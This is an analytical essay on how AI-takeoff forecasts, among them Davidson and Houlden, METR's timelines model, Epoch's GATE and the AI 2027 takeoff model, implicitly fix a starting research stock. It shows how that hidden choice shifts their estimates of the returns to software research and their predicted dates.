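Software efficiency cannot rise forever, so Davidson and Houlden set a ceiling and lower r by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. A field that starts with an r of 1.5 stops accelerating after a third of the doublings, when r falls to 1. They put the ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the software efficiency of the first fully automated research systems. The largest historical gain they found was two orders of magnitude in three years, for GPT-2. They acknowledge that the way r declines in their simulations could be badly wrong in either direction.

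### Stocks that nobody states

Most forecasters set the current growth rate of efficiency directly and choose a value for β, without writing down a research stock. Under the Jones law, these two numbers determine the stock, which equals 1/(β × growth rate) years of research at the current rate.

Using a measured growth rate removes one of the two errors, because that rate sets the length of the next doubling. In the invented field, fixing growth at 30% and keeping the four values of r gives divergence after about 490, 10, 5.7 and 4.4 years. The spread narrows only a little because most of it came from r.

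METR's simple timelines model from February 2026 is the clearest case. Its author, Thomas Kwa, sets software progress in January 2026 at fivefold a year, a continuous rate of 1.61, and draws β from between 0.3 and 1. The implied stock runs from 2.1 years of current research production at the low end of β to 0.6 years at the high end. ("Research production" here combines labour and compute, each with diminishing returns.)

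If research production stopped growing, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take 2.1 years when β is 0.3 and 5.6 years when β is 1. For the same current rate of efficiency growth, a smaller starting stock implies a higher β and a slower forecast, because recent progress must have come from a stock that was expanding very quickly. The stock cannot keep expanding that fast unless research production keeps growing.

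The model's inputs give some idea of which end of the range is more believable. Kwa assumes that labour doubles each year and compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. With his exponents, research production grows 2- to 2.5-fold a year before counting any automation. If it also grew at that rate in the past, the balanced-growth stock would be worth between 1.1 and 1.4 years, and β would lie between about 0.43 and 0.57. A β of 1 would require past growth of about fivefold a year. Growth that fast is possible in a young industry, but it would need to be justified, and the note describes its parameter ranges as educated guesses.

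The choice of starting stock affects the forecast, though less than in the toy model. The median forecast is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. Kwa finds that a higher β is one of the two changes that delay this date most. A β of 0.9, which implies a stock worth about eight months, moves it to around 2034. The delay is modest because human labour and compute keep growing however efficiency changes. A closed-loop model with fixed compute doesn't have this growth to limit the delay.

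Epoch AI's *GATE* has two Jones laws, one for software and one for hardware, each driven by spending on research. It has no explicit research stock, only a constant θ for how effective that spending is. Suppose a user measures software efficiency relative to today's, so that it starts at 1, and sets θ so that efficiency is currently tripling each year. With a difficulty exponent of 0.5, the implied stock of past research is worth 1.8 years of current research input. Raising the exponent to 1 leaves today's growth unchanged but cuts the implied stock to 0.9 years. The user has therefore changed the implied amount of past research by adjusting a parameter that appears to affect only future progress.

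Units matter more for hardware. *GATE* measures hardware efficiency in operations per year per dollar, and a leading chip achieves about 10^18. In those units, raising the exponent by 0.1 without refitting θ would divide the starting growth rate by about 63.

### Starting from a speed-up

Davidson and Houlden begin their simulations on the day AI systems take over all the research at one company. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that the takeover multiplies this pace by 2 to 32, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

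With their median β of 0.25, a three-month doubling time implies a stock worth 1.4 years of research at the recent pace. When research production jumps eightfold, the same stock is worth only about two months at the new pace. The initial speed-up therefore plays the same role as the stock-to-flow ratio in the toy model, and doubling the speed-up makes everything afterwards happen twice as fast. With their median values (r = 1.2, and λ times the weight on thinking work equal to 0.3), the model would diverge after about eleven months if there were no ceiling. With the ceiling, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to it.

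Surveys, a breakdown of the sources of speed-up and a simple economic model gave estimates from 5 to 28 for systems of roughly this ability. The forecast uses 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. The starting stock can be used to estimate how large this effect could be. If weaker systems had tripled research production for a year before full automation, they would have added three years' worth of research to a stock of 1.4 years. The fully automated workforce would then improve software at only 2.6 times today's pace, even though it would still produce eight times today's research.

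Davidson and Houlden draw r and the 0.3 figure independently, each from a wide range. Since β is the 0.3 figure divided by r, it can fall anywhere from 0.04 to 1.5, and the implied stock before the takeover ranges from three months to almost nine years. They defend this by saying that their best evidence concerns r, so a higher draw for the other figure should raise β. That is reasonable for r, but some of the simulated companies must have had very unusual histories. Discarding the draws whose stock is inconsistent with what is known about staff growth would be an easy improvement.

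Davidson and Houlden's main result is a probability of about 60% that the software feedback loop compresses more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten. A variant that starts from today's AI and ramps up gradually raises the second probability from 17% to 32%. The variant also uses a higher median r of 1.7, because Davidson and Houlden had lowered their main estimate of r to allow for progress made before the takeover, which the variant simulates directly.

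### Ten research-years in the AI 2027 forecast

One well-known forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), does state a research stock. It supplied the numbers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. It estimates how long humans alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, then divides that time by how much AI speeds up the work.

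One of these steps runs from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is far better. The step before it runs from an AI equal to a typical researcher at the company to one equal to the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that the later step needs twice as many doublings of cumulative research effort as the earlier one. They put the stock at the start of the earlier step at about 10 years of research at the 2025 rate, which they call a quick estimate, and guess that the step takes humans five years. The stock then grows from 10 to 15, a 1.5-fold rise. The later step needs two such rises, from 15 to 33.75, which take about 19 years. If the earlier step takes ten years instead, the later one takes 60 years.

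The table keeps their five years and changes only the starting stock. The returns are measured in doublings of AI's effect on the pace of research, not of efficiency. They use their estimate that the earlier step raises that effect fivefold.

| Assumed stock, in research-years | Doublings of effort in the five-year step | Implied returns | Human-only years for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 150 |
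| 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 30 |
| 10 (their value) | 0.58 | 4.0 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 7.2 | 14 |

With a starting stock of 1.25 research-years, the returns fall to 1, the threshold for acceleration. Kokotajlo and Lifland simulate this step with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years. That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the starting stock, because they held the stock at 10 "for simplicity" and varied only the five years, from 1 to 25.

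A starting stock of 10 years looks fair in 2025 units. If the whole field had always grown 15% a year, its stock in March 2027, when the scenario has AI taking over coding, would equal about 9.7 years of research at the 2025 rate. If frontier staff had always grown at the 0.86 rate, the figure would be 7.7. But the human-only years come from a workforce frozen at its size when the new AI arrives. If that workforce were twice as large as in 2025, the stock would equal only five years of its research, and the 19 would become 30. If the workforce had grown at the frontier rate, the stock would equal little more than one year of its research.

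These times assume that humans do the research without AI. In the simulations, AI makes research 25 times as fast at the start of the step and 250 times as fast at the end, and the median calendar time is 0.3 years. If calendar time rises in proportion to human-only time, the 30-year version takes about half a year and the 150-year version about two and a half years.

### Later versions of the same forecast

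*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to that work, describes the old r as a crude estimate, made by working backwards from the first human-only time. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The new model is based on how much better top researchers are than typical ones at choosing experiments, how quickly AI improves at this skill, and how fast ideas get harder to find. In the median case, with compute fixed and only this skill improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get faster over time in 38% of simulations.

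The starting stock is again implicit. The median calculation uses a β of 0.315, so if efficiency had been tripling each year, past research would equal 2.9 years of current research. That is less than a third of the 10 research-years in the earlier forecast, although part of the gap comes from different starting dates and units.

The new version also corrects a mistake in the old forecast of when AI would automate coding. That forecast implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research and kept it doubled, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This amounts to setting β to zero, which under the Jones law implies an infinite stock. With a β of 0.315 and research held at the doubled pace, growth would return to its old rate once efficiency had risen ninefold. This correction and lower estimates of how much early AI helps made the forecast date about two years later.

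In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, which made these forecasts, found another problem with the starting point. Its model had treated today's pace of progress as the work of humans alone. That was harmless when AI contributed little, but the group now thinks AI is speeding up research noticeably. The model therefore assumed too little growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) behind today's progress, then added AI's help on top, which made the forecast too fast.

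The update also simulates the training run needed to turn a software improvement into a better model, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. Davidson and Houlden had tried something similar and found almost no effect, possibly because they let developers use part of each software gain to shorten training.

The group now prefers to start from measured speed-ups when forecasting the date when AI can replace a company's human coders. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes coding twice as fast today, that the speed-up's excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that replacement needs a 20-fold speed-up. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 21 months. This calculation doesn't use a research stock, but its result is sensitive to the value chosen for today's speed-up. It would give 44 months if today's speed-up were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

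### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether r, multiplied by the responses of capabilities to efficiency and of research effort to capabilities, already exceeds 1, rather than forecasting a date. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (one unit of its natural logarithm) adds about 6.5 points to the index. If r is 1, each point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%, for the product to reach 1.

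Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies of AI's help with engineering had not clearly found any benefit. Anthropic's researchers have since reported a fourfold gain, which is probably too high. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well below 15%. They add that a gain on the tasks people do overstates the gain in research as a whole, because labour is only one input.

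The threshold is 1/(6.5 × r), so it changes with r. The table uses their assumption that research effort triples each year. It gives estimates of r over two years for three of the efficiency gains they cite and three initial stocks, including the 11 months that their growth ratio implies.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold, stock of 0.5 years | Threshold, stock of 11 months | Threshold, stock of 3 years |
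|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| 3.5-fold | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| 10-fold | 9% | 7% | 4% |

With a threefold gain, a starting stock worth three years instead of 11 months lowers the threshold to the 9% they calculated. With a tenfold gain, the threshold is at or below 9% for all of these stocks. Their finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore holds only if r is below about 1.8.

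If AI's true productivity gain were only twofold, it would come to about 4% a point, which would restore some margin because r would have to exceed 3.5. Among the nine combinations in the table, only a tenfold gain with a three-year stock gives an r that high. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be rising because each recent generation of models has helped researchers far more than early ones did.
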